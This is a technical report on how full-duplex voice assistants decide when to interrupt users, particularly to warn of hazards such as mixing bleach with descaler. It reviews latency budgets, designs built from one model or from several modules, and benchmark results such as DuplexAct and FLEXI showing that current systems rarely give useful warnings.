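Users can remove some of the uncertainty by saying in advance which sounds matter. In *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026), the user names a sound to listen for, such as a knock at the door, and the model decides from moment to moment whether to interrupt with a notification. A deaf cook could ask to be notified when the smoke alarm sounds. The model then has to recognise only that sound, which is far easier than judging whether each noise in the house matters.

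### Reasoning while the user talks

Recognising a danger can take reasoning, and a language model usually reasons by writing out its thoughts before it answers. SHANKS, the method that Chiang and colleagues developed for their mathematics tutor, lets the model do this while the user is still talking.

At 4.0 seconds, the software passes the first four-second chunk, which contains the remark about bleach in the bucket, to the model. While the user keeps talking, the model writes notes that the system does not read aloud, perhaps recording that the bucket now contains bleach. At 8.0 seconds, the second chunk arrives, containing the words "acid descaler", and the model processes it together with the first chunk and its own notes. If it now detects that the user is in danger, it ends its notes with an "interrupt" marker and writes a warning. The system turns the warning into speech while the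 user is talking about limescale.

Chunks can't be very short, because the software cuts the model off if it is still writing when the next chunk arrives. Chiang and colleagues' model, which has seven billion parameters (numbers set during training), can produce about 320 tokens in four seconds on one graphics processor. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

For the test, Chiang and colleagues had a weak language model and a stronger one solve school mathematics problems step by step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the solutions into 1,280 correct and 1,140 faulty ones and rewrote them in a conversational style. A speech program then read them out. The researchers compared SHANKS with a version that had to decide without reasoning. They also built a version that used a speech recogniser and a text-only language model instead of a single speech model.

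| | Correct solutions interrupted | Faulty solutions interrupted | Valid share of interruptions in faulty solutions | Average delay after the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1.4% | 13.8% | 26.8% | 6.5 s |
| SHANKS, single speech model | 30.6% | 84.8% | 63.9% | 5.1 s |
| SHANKS, recogniser and text model | 24.9% | 86.1% | 78.3% | 6.9 s |

An interruption was valid if GPT-4o rated the student's statement as wrong or unclear and the model's response to it as correct. Multiplying the two middle columns gives the share of faulty solutions that received a valid interruption, which was about 4% without reasoning, 54% for the single speech model and 67% for the version with a text model. Reasoning therefore made a large difference on this task, and the quality of the model doing it also mattered. Chiang and colleagues attribute the third version's lead to its text model, which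 had much more training in reasoning.

The results for correct solutions are less encouraging. About a quarter of the single model's interruptions there were valid, because some students reached the right answer by odd or unclear steps, but it still interrupted roughly 23% of correct solutions without good reason. That rate might be acceptable for a tutor, because many solutions will contain mistakes. In a kitchen, almost every turn is harmless, so an assistant with the same rate would interrupt more than one turn in five unnecessarily.

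SHANKS's lag behind the user depends on where a word falls in its chunk. The model receives a word spoken at the start of a chunk almost four seconds later and a word spoken at the end almost immediately, but it still has to reason about the word. In the bathroom example, the user finishes saying "descaler" at 7.1 seconds and the chunk ends at 8.0. If the model can reach its conclusion in 80 tokens, it finishes at 9.0 seconds, early enough for the warning to be useful. If it needs all 320, it finishes at 12.0, after the user has stopped talking and just when an ordinary turn-based system would have spoken.

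SHANKS cannot reason during a turn that ends before the first chunk is complete. "The chip pan's on fire, I'm getting some water" is one such turn. It takes about three seconds to say, and water thrown on burning oil can turn a pan fire into a fireball. People are likely to make short, frantic remarks like this in an emergency, and for these SHANKS is no faster than a system that waits for the user to finish.

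When a delay of a few seconds would do no harm, an assistant can use the same method to check facts before it speaks. Chiang and colleagues also tested SHANKS on spoken travel requests that required querying booking services. It completed 56.9% of the necessary queries correctly while the user was still talking. But it fully completed only 35.2% of the requests, compared with 63.2% for a model that listened to the end first, mainly because it seldom repeated a query that had failed. Combining the two methods raised the rate to 62.3%. An assistant that starts checking early should therefore check again when it has heard more.

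### Deciding several times a second

An assistant can react sooner if it takes in speech in much smaller pieces. *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a voice model that works in "micro-turns". The model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence, and repeats. Nothing marks the end of the user's turn. The company argues that separate turn detectors are much less intelligent than the model they control, and that this rules out requests such as "interrupt when I say something wrong".

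*AmphionLive* (Wu, 2026), released in December, describes an open system that decides every 80 milliseconds whether to speak or let the user speak. In the bathroom example, a system that works in 80-millisecond steps has received the whole word "descaler" by 7.2 seconds at the latest.

After receiving the word, a voice model still has to act on it. At the speed of Chiang and colleagues' model, it could generate 16 tokens of reasoning in 200 milliseconds, or about six in 80 milliseconds, but it also has to produce other output in that time. It can react to a danger that it recognises at once, but it doesn't have time to work anything out.

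Both systems therefore pass harder questions to a slower model in the background, as GPT-Live does. The voice model might warn about mixing bleach and acid unaided, because the combination is well known. But if a user says, "I've been taking two of the 500s every three hours since Friday," the background model has to calculate the dose. If these are 500-milligram paracetamol tablets, the user is taking eight grams a day, twice the usual maximum for an adult. The delay hardly matters here, because a few more seconds add little to an overdose that has built up over days.

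Thinking Machines' voice model then has to choose when to report the background model's result. The company designed it to report results at a moment that suits what the user is doing and to avoid changing the subject abruptly. That is appropriate for a search result, but a warning about poisonous gas requires an abrupt change of subject, so the background model would have to mark some results as too urgent to wait.

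### One model or several

Designers of full-duplex systems disagree mainly about whether the part that decides when to speak should be separate from the part that understands language. Chen and Yu (2025), in *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue*, call the modular approach "engineered" synchronisation and the single-model approach "learned" synchronisation.

Ge and colleagues use emergencies to argue for the single model. A module that decides when to speak can often rely on clues such as silence, intonation or an unfinished clause. But interrupting for an emergency depends on facts, such as the danger of mixing bleach with acid, that the language model contains and a small controller doesn't.

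Their other argument concerns how language models generate speech. An ordinary language model predicts the next token in one sequence. Once it has begun its answer, every new token belongs to that answer, so the sequence has no place for what the user says meanwhile. An external controller can hold the answer back until the user has finished, but the system then processes the user's speech twice, which nearly doubles the delay. Running two copies of the model at once, one to speak and one to listen, takes more computing power, and the speaking copy misses anything the user says while it speaks. Ge and colleagues recommend that the model instead predict a pair of tokens at each step, one for the user's audio and one for its own, so that it follows both voices all the time. Such a model would also constantly predict what the user will say next, as the formula for half a sentence requires.

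The argument about knowledge is convincing against small turn detectors, but a control module doesn't have to be small. *Phoenix-VAD* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plug-in module, built from a language model, that detects the end of a turn. The most accurate version of SHANKS was also modular, with a speech recogniser feeding a text model that decided when to interrupt. In Ge and colleagues' test, Moshi, the only open system they list as a true single-model design, had by far the lowest emergency score. Moshi's language model is weak by current standards, so this result doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the strength of the language model matters more than where it sits in the system.

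The argument about generation is now dated as well, because pairs of tokens are no longer the only way for a model to listen while speaking. Thinking Machines' model alternates short stretches of input and output in a single sequence, so it takes in the user's speech while it speaks, without predicting the user's audio. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did much the same in *D2* by retraining existing turn-based models to take in and produce speech in small chunks.

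Modular designs need less training, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer can leave the language model unchanged. They can also be more accurate. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) compares how several systems handle users who talk over them in English. A turn-based model with a separate voice detector handled 80.9% of these cases correctly, compared with 74.4% for the best full-duplex model.

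Modules can also be fast. *HiThink Turn* (2026) presents a control module that works on chunks of 240 milliseconds. It takes 0.16 seconds to decide, and the complete system responds in about 0.63 seconds. When the researchers let the module act as soon as it had heard enough of a user's interruption to identify what the user wanted, its average decision time fell from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds, and its success rate rose from 89% to 98%. The module's predictions were the same as before, but the old rule had delayed acting on them by about two seconds.

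After an accident, investigators will want to know why an assistant interrupted or stayed silent. A separate timing module can log every score it produces, but *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a model with built-in timing may leave less evidence of how it made its decisions. Researchers can still partly look inside such a model. Xie and colleagues traced their model's choice between speaking and silence largely to one of its many attention heads, components that select which earlier information the model uses, but this is far from explaining why the model chose one or the other.

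A modular design also suits short lists of fixed rules for known hazards, because a developer can add or test a rule without retraining the voice model. But many modular systems pass on only a transcript, which leaves out sounds such as a gasp, an alarm or a laugh that shows the speaker is joking. A sensible compromise would be to give a separate hazard detector both the audio and the words, and let it override the voice model's usual practice of waiting for the speaker to finish.

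### From the danger word to the warning

Published measurements allow an estimate of how long a warning takes. The fast design here is Chang and colleagues' version of the open model Qwen3-Omni, which works in 80-millisecond steps without writing out any reasoning. It starts to answer 0.52 seconds after a user stops speaking. The slow design is SHANKS with four-second chunks.

Two more delays add to the total. *DuplexCadence* (2026) reports that turning text into speech takes 0.20 seconds in the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, or 0.07 after optimisation. If the model runs in a data centre, sound also has to travel there and back. *InteractionBench* (2026) finds a difference of about 1.5 seconds between GPT-Live's timing on its server and what the user's device receives, caused by the network and by buffering, which means storing a little sound in advance so that playback doesn't stutter.

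This is the budget for the bathroom scene, counted from the end of the word "descaler":

| Stage | Fast design | Slow design |
|---|---|---|
| The word waits for its chunk to end | At most 0.08 s | 0.9 s |
| The model decides and composes the first words | Most of the remaining time | 1 to 4 s |
| The system produces the first sound | Included | 0.07 to 0.2 s |
| Subtotal | 0.5 s | 2.0 to 5.1 s |
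| Network and buffering | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 3.5 to 6.6 s |

The user speaks for another 4.4 seconds after saying "descaler". The fast design warns them more than two seconds before they finish. The slow one starts its warning between 0.9 seconds before they finish and 2.2 seconds after.

The budget combines measurements from different systems, so its totals are approximate. Chang and colleagues timed answers to finished questions, and an interruption might take longer because the model has no silence to prompt it. The range for the slow design is at least plausible, since Chiang and colleagues measured an average of 5.1 seconds for mistakes in mathematics. The wait in the top row would have risen to four seconds if the user had happened to say "descaler" at the start of a chunk.

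In the fast design, the connection takes three times as long as the model. A developer who has cut the model's delay to half a second will gain more from moving the hazard detector onto the user's phone than from making the model faster. However, the phone's hardware limits what it can run. MiniCPM-o 4.5 takes in sound one second at a time, and according to *DuplexCadence*, even on a data-centre processor it originally needed 1.14 seconds to handle each second while it was speaking, so it fell steadily further behind the user. Optimisation cut this to 0.98 seconds, just fast enough to keep up.

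### What speed costs in accuracy

Chang and colleagues trained the same model to work with chunks of different lengths, which makes it possible to see what the model loses by deciding faster. They measured general ability with VoiceBench, a set of spoken tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and safety, scored out of 100.

| Version of Qwen3-Omni | Delay before answering | Pauses in which it stays silent | General ability |
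|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms chunks | 0.52 s | 21% | 70.1 |
| 320 ms chunks | 0.71 s | 26% | 71.6 |
| 1,040 ms chunks | 1.38 s | 62% | 73.0 |
| Original, waits for the whole turn | Not comparable | Not comparable | 86.8 |

Shortening the chunks from about a second to 80 milliseconds lowers the model's general ability score by only three points. Most of the loss comes from making the model full-duplex, whatever the chunk length. On the reasoning part of the test, the original model scored 87.5 and the fastest version scored 64.5. On following instructions, the score fell from 80.7 to 37.2. A rule such as "interrupt only if somebody may get hurt" is an instruction, so a model that has lost about half its ability to follow instructions is a poor choice to carry it out.

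Short chunks most harm the assistant's ability to wait through a user's pauses. The fastest version spoke during almost four out of five of them. It would often speak soon after the word "descaler", but only because it speaks at nearly every opportunity, so it would also constantly cut users off by accident.

Very short chunks can also directly impair a model's understanding. When Xie and colleagues shortened their chunks from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds, accuracy on a test of sound, music and speech fell from 58% to 50%. Lengthening them from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds raised accuracy by only one point and doubled the delay. The best length probably differs between models, since Chang and colleagues' model worked well with chunks of 0.08 seconds.

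Time to reason makes a larger difference than chunk length. Thinking Machines compared its model with commercial ones on Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning problems, and separately measured how quickly each started to answer in conversation:

| Model and setting | Delay before answering | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, voice model alone | 0.40 s | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 71.3% |
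| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 96.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, extended reasoning | 1.63 s | 96.6% |

With its background model switched on, Thinking Machines' system scored 96.5%, a gain of some 25 points. The extra delay, measured in ordinary conversation, was less than half a second, which would be worth accepting in almost any emergency for that much accuracy. But a model may need little thought before it replies in ordinary conversation, and the reasoning problems are harder and probably take longer. A difficult case may require something closer to the one to four seconds that the slow design in the budget spends on reasoning.

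A designer can run both kinds of recognition at once, with the voice model reacting to the dangers it can recognise immediately and the background model checking the rest. The two will sometimes disagree. If the voice model warns the user about a poison and the background model identifies it a second later as part of a novel, the assistant can only apologise and ask the user to go on with the story.

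## How current systems perform in tests

A fast full-duplex system could warn the user in the bathroom while they are still talking about limescale. Between September 2025 and October 2026, three research teams published benchmarks that test whether existing systems interrupt when they should. None found a system that does so reliably.

### FLEXI

Ge and colleagues, who published the earliest of the three, used a language model to write the emergency cases and a synthesiser to turn them into speech, then checked the results by hand. They played the cases to four systems and left enough silence at the end for a full reply. GPT-4o scored the replies to the emergency cases out of 5, and a reply can earn points even if it starts after the user has finished.

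FLEXI also contains harmless speech, which shows how often the same systems talk over a user who is in no danger. This speech includes ordinary turns, where the user expects an answer at the end, and backchannel cases, where the user wants only an occasional "mhm".

| System | Took over in an emergency | Emergency score | Started before the end of an ordinary turn | Took over in a backchannel case |
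|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 39.0% | 0.81 | 78.5% | 57.8% |
| Freeze-Omni | 53.5% | 1.84 | 12.0% | 60.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 0% | 1.72 | 0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2.19 | 0% | 4.5% |

Moshi and Freeze-Omni interrupted the user in many emergencies, but they interrupted even more often when the user wanted only an acknowledgment such as "mhm". Moshi also started speaking too early in 78.5% of ordinary turns, twice its rate in emergencies. Ge and colleagues conclude that the open systems interrupt mainly because their turn-taking is poor. Gemini had the highest emergency score but never interrupted in an emergency.

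The comparison with harmless speech is rough because the cases differ in more than the danger. Freeze-Omni started early in only 12% of the ordinary turns, so that column alone would suggest that it reacts strongly to emergencies. FLEXI also reports takeovers and emergency scores as separate averages, which don't show whether Freeze-Omni recognised the emergency in the cases where it interrupted.

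### DuplexAct

Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only what a system says when it interrupts. They ran 400 interruption trials on each of ten systems. In half the trials the user describes something dangerous, and in the other half the user needs help, for example because they can't choose between several travel recommendations. Software counts the interruptions, and GPT-5.4 then classifies each one as useful or not.

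| System | Interrupted, all trials | Help trials | Safety trials | Useful share of interruptions | Useful interruptions in 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 67.5% | 89.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 36.8% | 37.5% | 36.0% | 0% | 0 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 29.2% | 43.0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 25.5% | 40.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9.8% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 17.9% | 7 |
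| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 8.8% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 3 |
| FLM-Audio | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 2.2% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 66.7% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0% | 14.3% | 1 |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |

Freeze-Omni did best, interrupting with something useful in 5.0% of all trials. It interrupted in 25.5% of trials, and 19.6% of those interruptions were useful. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted usefully in 0.8% of trials. Moshi interrupted 270 times but never said anything useful. Two-thirds of Qwen's interruptions were useful, but there were only nine of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

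The systems did worse in emergencies than they did overall. Only one of Freeze-Omni's 20 useful interruptions came in a safety trial, and the other 19 came in help trials. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted 12 users who were describing a hazard, and none of those interruptions was useful. Even if all seven of MiniCPM-o's useful interruptions were safety warnings, the ten systems together would have given only eight useful warnings in 2,000 safety trials, or 0.4%.

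### Whether DuplexAct demands a warning too early

The low rate for safety warnings could be a fault of the test. GPT-5.4 wrote the safety dialogues, and Dong and colleagues then used a language model to cut each user's utterance at the earliest point where the hazard became identifiable. They also required an interruption to start at least a second before the utterance ended. If they played the cut version, a system would have to speak before anybody could know about the danger. In the bathroom example, the cut version would end at 7.1 seconds, just after "acid descaler", so the warning would have to start by 6.1 seconds, when the user has only got as far as "pouring in the".

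Dong and colleagues don't state which version they played, but their timing figures offer a clue. For each interruption they counted, they report how long after a preset target moment the system started to speak, not how quickly it reacted. A negative figure means it spoke before the target.

The test is probably not impossible, because the audio must have continued past the target in many trials. If it had ended at the target, every interruption that counted would have started at least a second before the target, and no median could have been later than that. In the safety trials, Moshi's median was 0.28 seconds before the target over 92 interruptions, and MiniCPM-o's was 0.35 seconds before it over 14. Qwen's only interruption came 0.09 seconds after the target.

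It may still be too strict. If the user talks for only 1.2 seconds after the target, a system that starts its warning after half a second would fail because only 0.7 seconds of speech remain, even though few people could react faster. Dong and colleagues don't report how much speech followed the target, so it is unclear how often this happened.

Even the interruptions that met the strict deadline were rarely useful, often because they came too early. In safety trials, GPT-Realtime-2.1 typically started 1.9 seconds before the target and Raon-SpeechChat 5.6 seconds before it, when there was nothing yet to warn about. The simulated user always stops talking when interrupted, so a system that interrupts too early never hears about the hazard and has no second chance to warn the user. This design may make talkative systems look somewhat worse than they are. It probably makes little difference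 for Moshi, which almost never gave a warning even when Peng and colleagues let it hear the whole hazard and then left ten seconds of silence.

### Interrupting with and without instructions

A different team published the similarly named *DuplexAct-Bench* a few weeks earlier (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They tested 12 systems on 1,290 trials in English and Chinese. The trials cover six behaviours, including interrupting a user who is still talking.

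The tests covered interruptions under three conditions. In the first, called the standing profile, the system received written instructions about its behaviour before the conversation began. In the second, the user asked the system during the conversation to interrupt. In the third, the system had no instruction and had to infer from the situation that it should interrupt.

To succeed, a system had to start a relevant interruption after the earliest moment when one made sense and before the user's audio ended. It also had to score at least 2.5 out of 5 for content. GPT-4o gave up to two points for including the required information, one for following the instructions and one for fitting the context. Another model gave the last point for a suitable tone of voice.

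| System | Standing profile | Request during the session | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | 50.0% | 0% | 15.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 28.8% | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 18.8% | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | 17.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Native Audio | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 2.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Moshi | 0% | 0% | 0% |
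| Grok Voice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best scores under the three conditions were 50.0%, 16.3% and 15.0%. Most users who are about to mix bleach with acid won't have asked their assistant to watch for it. Unless the developer's standing instructions include a rule about such dangers, the last column applies to these users, and the median score there across all 12 systems was 2.5%. Some systems can evidently produce a suitable interruption if they are told in advance what to listen for, but they rarely detect unaided that one is needed. This favours giving an assistant a short written list of hazards over relying on its general judgement.

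However, the drop from 50% to 15% is only weak evidence for this, because Xing and colleagues used different scenarios for each condition, and some may have been harder. Nemotron's score fell from 50% to zero when the user made the request aloud, then rose to 15% when nobody asked for anything, and the amount of instruction can't explain that pattern. Nemotron also failed every trial in which its standing profile told it to stay silent, so it may lead in interrupting partly because it is generally quick to talk.

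Many of these interruptions also have nothing to do with danger, so the 15% is not a success rate for emergency warnings. In one trial, for example, the assistant should object when the user wants to consider job applicants' marriage and pregnancy plans.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a system speaks up unasked after a cue such as an alarm. Qwen3.5-Omni succeeded in 8.8% of these trials and the other 11 systems in none, so reluctance to talk over people can't be the only reason systems fail.

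### Systems that ignore permission to interrupt

*Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions help much less than the 50% score suggests. It tested six systems that had been told before the conversation when to interrupt, for example if the user contradicts an earlier statement. The systems interrupted as instructed in only 1.7% to 11.7% of cases. MiniCPM-o scored 1.7%, compared with 28.8% under Xing and colleagues' standing profile. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and their scenarios and scoring rules differ, so a score from either benchmark is a poor guide to what a system will do elsewhere.

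In one of Tang and colleagues' scenarios, which comes close to an emergency, the user casually mentions a dangerously wrong belief and makes plans based on it. Gemini never interrupted correctly when instructed to, but it passed 95.8% of the time when instructed to listen silently. The high listening score doesn't show that Gemini was following instructions, because it also stayed silent when instructed to interrupt.

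The cases were clear enough for people. Tang and colleagues played them to 11 volunteers and asked about every two seconds whether the assistant should stay silent, give a backchannel or interrupt. The volunteers chose correctly in 84.1% of cases. But when the researchers withheld the instructions, accuracy on the interruption cases fell by 36.5 percentage points. People, too, often let a speaker finish unless told to interrupt. Most of these cases involve minor problems, such as a forgotten word or a factual error, rather than danger, so the volunteers might have interrupted more readily to warn of a gas leak.

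Giving the assistant spoken permission to interrupt made no difference in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The user began by telling it to interrupt "straight away" if they mentioned doing something dangerous. Moshi and PersonaPlex then each started speaking after 7% of the hazards and 6% of the harmless comparison sentences.

### Accidental interruptions and silent understanding

Systems that interrupt often mostly do so by accident, and those that best understand what the user is saying usually wait. GPT Realtime 2.1 is the clearest example. In Xing and colleagues' interruption trials, its replies had the highest average content score of all 12 systems, 4.12 out of 5, but it succeeded in at most 2.5% of trials under any condition because they almost always came at the wrong time.

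To tell whether a system interrupts by accident, researchers have to compare how it responds to descriptions of hazards and to harmless speech. A separate test in DuplexAct allows a rough comparison. Dong and colleagues played the same systems recordings of ordinary conversation in which somebody talks without a noticeable pause and the assistant should keep quiet. Six of the ten systems talked over this harmless speech more often than over a user describing a hazard. Raon-SpeechChat talked over harmless speech 56.5% of the time and over descriptions of hazards 36.0% of the time.

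Three systems, by contrast, talked over the hazardous recordings more often than the harmless ones. Moshi talked over 46.0% of the hazardous recordings and 25.0% of the harmless ones, BayLing-Duplex over 15.5% and 8.0%, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 over 6.0% and 0.5%. None of their interruptions in the safety trials was useful, so the higher rates don't show that the systems were reacting to danger. The recordings also differ in kind, since the harmless ones are real conversations without long pauses and the hazardous ones are synthetic. A pause in the synthetic speech would be enough to trigger a system that relies on silence.

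Peng and colleagues made a much fairer comparison. They wrote two versions of each of 40 monologues, changing only one sentence, in which the user either described an imminent dangerous action or said something neutral. They shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds so that no system could use a pause as a cue to speak. They counted how often a system began a response of at least four words within four seconds of the end of the changed sentence.

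| System | Started after a neutral sentence | Started after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42% | 42% |
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 16% |
| Moshi | 7% | 10% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia VoiceChat | 0% | 0% |

Raon-SpeechChat interrupted equally often after hazards and harmless turns, so its interruptions give no information about danger. PersonaPlex interrupted 1.6 times as often after hazards as after harmless turns. If one turn in 100,000 contains an emergency, an interruption from PersonaPlex would raise the probability of an emergency to only 1.6 in 100,000. The hypothetical detector in the earlier calculation was 900 times as likely to flag an emergency as a harmless turn, and it was still not good enough to justify interrupting.

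Silence had a far larger effect than danger on whether the systems spoke. When Peng and colleagues inserted a 1.5-second pause after a neutral sentence, PersonaPlex spoke in 83% of trials and MiniCPM-o in 98%. A direct question prompted PersonaPlex to speak in 34% of trials, even though the user kept talking. PersonaPlex can therefore respond to some speech without waiting for a pause, but a hazard has little effect on it.

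### Ability or training

A voice assistant may stay silent in an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because its developers built or trained it to wait. The reason seems to differ between systems.

GPT-Realtime's design explains much of its silence. Tang and colleagues left it out of their tests because its programming interface doesn't let the model decide for itself when to start speaking. If that also holds for version 2.1, which the other two teams tested, the model had no proper way to interrupt on purpose. In that case, its 12 interruptions in the safety trials, most of which came before the hazard was clear, were probably accidental. Its high content score shows that it can respond well when it does speak, though only some of the trials behind that score involve danger.

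Moshi and PersonaPlex rarely warn the user even when nobody else is talking. Peng and colleagues also tested whether these two models came close to speaking when they stayed silent. At each 80-millisecond step, they measured the probability that the model would produce a word instead of silence. This probability rose after a direct question or a pause, but it was slightly lower after a false claim than after a neutral sentence. The researchers didn't report the same measurement for hazards, but the result suggests that the models weren't close to correcting the user when they stayed silent.

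Training can make a system speak less often without making it better at recognizing hazards. PersonaPlex spoke after 10% of neutral sentences and 16% of hazards. In a version with further training in turn-taking, those rates fell to 1% and 4%. Moshi spoke after 10% of hazards, and a similarly retrained version spoke after only 1%. Developers who judge such training only by the drop in accidental cut-offs won't notice if it also removes the few justified interruptions.

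Systems also tend to do well at what their developers trained them to do. Dong and colleagues report that Raon-SpeechChat, whose developers trained it with a special marker for backchannels, produced suitable ones in 31.0% of cases, while no other system exceeded 6.2%. Training might improve emergency warnings in the same way, since a model can learn to interrupt because of what somebody says, as Chiang and colleagues' mathematics tutor did.

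Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba provide further evidence that voice models can be trained to interrupt. In *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, they trained a small add-on that tells a voice model when to speak. They used 2,981 hours of conversation, most of it real, in clips of up to two minutes with an average of 2.26 interruptions each. Developers can set the add-on to anything from "patient", which never interrupts, to "assertive", which always starts before the user has finished. However, Pan and colleagues count any such early start as an interruption, including the slight overlaps common in everyday talk. The add-on also learns from when people usually interrupt, which in ordinary conversation is seldom to prevent an emergency such as a poisoning.

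More conversational training may not be enough if a model reasons less well while somebody is talking. When the four commercial systems tested in DuplexAct had to resume after a user interrupted them, they adapted their answer correctly in 78.6% to 90.3% of the cases where they resumed in time. When they had to keep talking and take account of a remark made while they spoke, the figures were 39.3% to 57.3%. Dong and colleagues infer that a model's reasoning carries over more easily to a fresh answer than to listening and speaking at once. An assistant that interrupts has to judge what the user is saying while the user is still talking, so it may have the same weakness.

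One experiment would do much to separate the two explanations for commercial systems. Researchers could play GPT-Realtime-2.1 or Gemini a hazard from Peng and colleagues' monologues, followed by ten seconds of silence. If the system then warned the user, it would have recognised the danger, and its design or training would explain why it stays silent during the user's turn. If it kept talking about the user's day without giving a warning, its developers would first have to make it respond to danger at all.

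### Synthetic users and AI judges

All three teams used synthetic speech in their test emergencies. Dong and colleagues gave their simulated users five voices that differed in age and accent. Human raters scored the naturalness of this speech at 3.43 out of 5, and about 23% of the ratings were below "acceptable". A frightened person may speak faster, stumble over words or shout, which makes the words harder to recognise but the emergency easier to notice. The systems' test scores could therefore be higher or lower than they would be in real emergencies.

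Recordings of real users would help test when a voice assistant speaks, and companies have them. When OpenAI tested GPT-Live for harmful content, it used audio from users who had agreed to share it. But its testers transcribed the audio and judged only the model's response, so the test did not measure when the model would have spoken. Real emergencies will also be rare in such recordings.

AI judges are another source of error. In DuplexAct, GPT-5.4 wrote the synthetic dialogues, decided during each trial whether the system had taken the floor, and judged whether the interruption was useful. Dong and colleagues had 20 students check a tenth of the test cases, and for each of the 20 safety cases in the sample, a majority agreed with the label. This check supports the choice of cases, but it doesn't test GPT-5.4's judgments of what the systems said.

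Tang and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 180 human verdicts, and it agreed with 88.9% of them. That is respectable for behaviours that succeed about half the time. But no system succeeded at interrupting in more than 11.7% of cases, so with a judge that is wrong one time in nine, a large share of the successes could be false or missed.

Under the points system in DuplexAct-Bench, a reply that contains none of the required information can still score above the pass mark of 2.5, because it can get three points for following instructions, fitting the context and having the right tone. The rule that an interruption must be relevant should catch most such replies, but whoever applies it has to make the same judgement about content that the points were meant to settle.

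### Measuring false alarms

None of the three benchmarks pairs its emergencies with harmless but otherwise identical sentences. A system that interrupted with a plausible warning about chemicals whenever a user was cleaning could therefore do well in DuplexAct's chemical cases. It would lose marks in the tests of waiting and staying silent only if it also talked over users discussing other things.

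Peng and colleagues' monologues show how to build a better test, as does *When Intent Arrives Late* (2026), a benchmark in which the same opening words can lead to either a harmless or a harmful request. It tests whether a system helps with something it should refuse, but the method would also work for testing warnings. Two recordings could start with the same words, after which one user says they had put bleach in the bucket before adding the descaler and the other says they had rinsed the bucket out. The assistant should interrupt only the first user.

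A useful test also needs far more harmless speech than any of these teams used. If a system stays silent through *n* independent harmless turns, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. MiniCPM-o raised no false alarms in Peng and colleagues' 200 neutral trials, so its true rate could still be about 1.5%. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because those trials repeat the same 40 monologues. In the earlier example, an assistant that checks every turn for any emergency needed a rate below 0.09%. Showing that a system meets that standard would take about 3,300 harmless turns without a false alarm.

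### Newer models

None of the three benchmarks covers GPT-Live-1. OpenAI reports that the model scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. The tests OpenAI lists cover pauses, turn-taking, backchannels, interruptions, background speech, speed and the use of other software. According to Dong and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, the first two versions of Full-Duplex-Bench don't test whether the assistant interrupts the user. A model could therefore make a large gain on them just by getting better at waiting and yielding to the user.

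An AI-generated article by 尝鲜派 (2026), *说话慢总被AI抢话打断，阿里新语音模型能解决不？*, quotes three of the ten scores that Alibaba published for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which appeared on 30 November 2026. The model responded to 94.50% of users' interruptions, took its turn after 99.16% of finished utterances and kept talking through 96.94% of backchannels. These scores are impressive for ordinary conversation, but none of them measures whether the model would warn somebody in danger either.

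GPT-Live has some of the features needed to speak up unasked. OpenAI's safeguards check what the user and the model say during a conversation, and can play a spoken safety message if they detect content that may be unsafe. OpenAI built these safeguards to stop harmful conversations, so they would be unlikely to respond to a user chatting about a bucket of bleach.

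## Ways of breaking in, and alternatives to it

An assistant that has recognised a danger can stay silent, talk over the user, show a message, sound a tone or wait until the user takes a breath. The last three disrupt the user less than talking over them, but most deliver the warning later or with less information.

### From a screen message to a full interruption

The table starts with the option that disrupts the speaker least. The delays are rough estimates, measured from the moment the assistant could have started to speak.

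| Option | What it takes from the speaker | Extra delay before the user knows what is wrong | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message on a screen | Nothing | Until the user looks | The user's eyes are on the road or the bucket |
| Tone | A moment's attention | Two or three seconds, if the user has to ask what it means | The user thinks it comes from another device |
| A doubtful "Hmm?" | A moment's attention | Two or three seconds, if the user asks | The user hears it as agreement |
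| Warning in the next short pause | The chance to carry on after the pause | The rest of the sentence | The harm happens first |
| One-word warning | Half a second of overlap | None, if the word is clear enough | The user can't tell what to stop |
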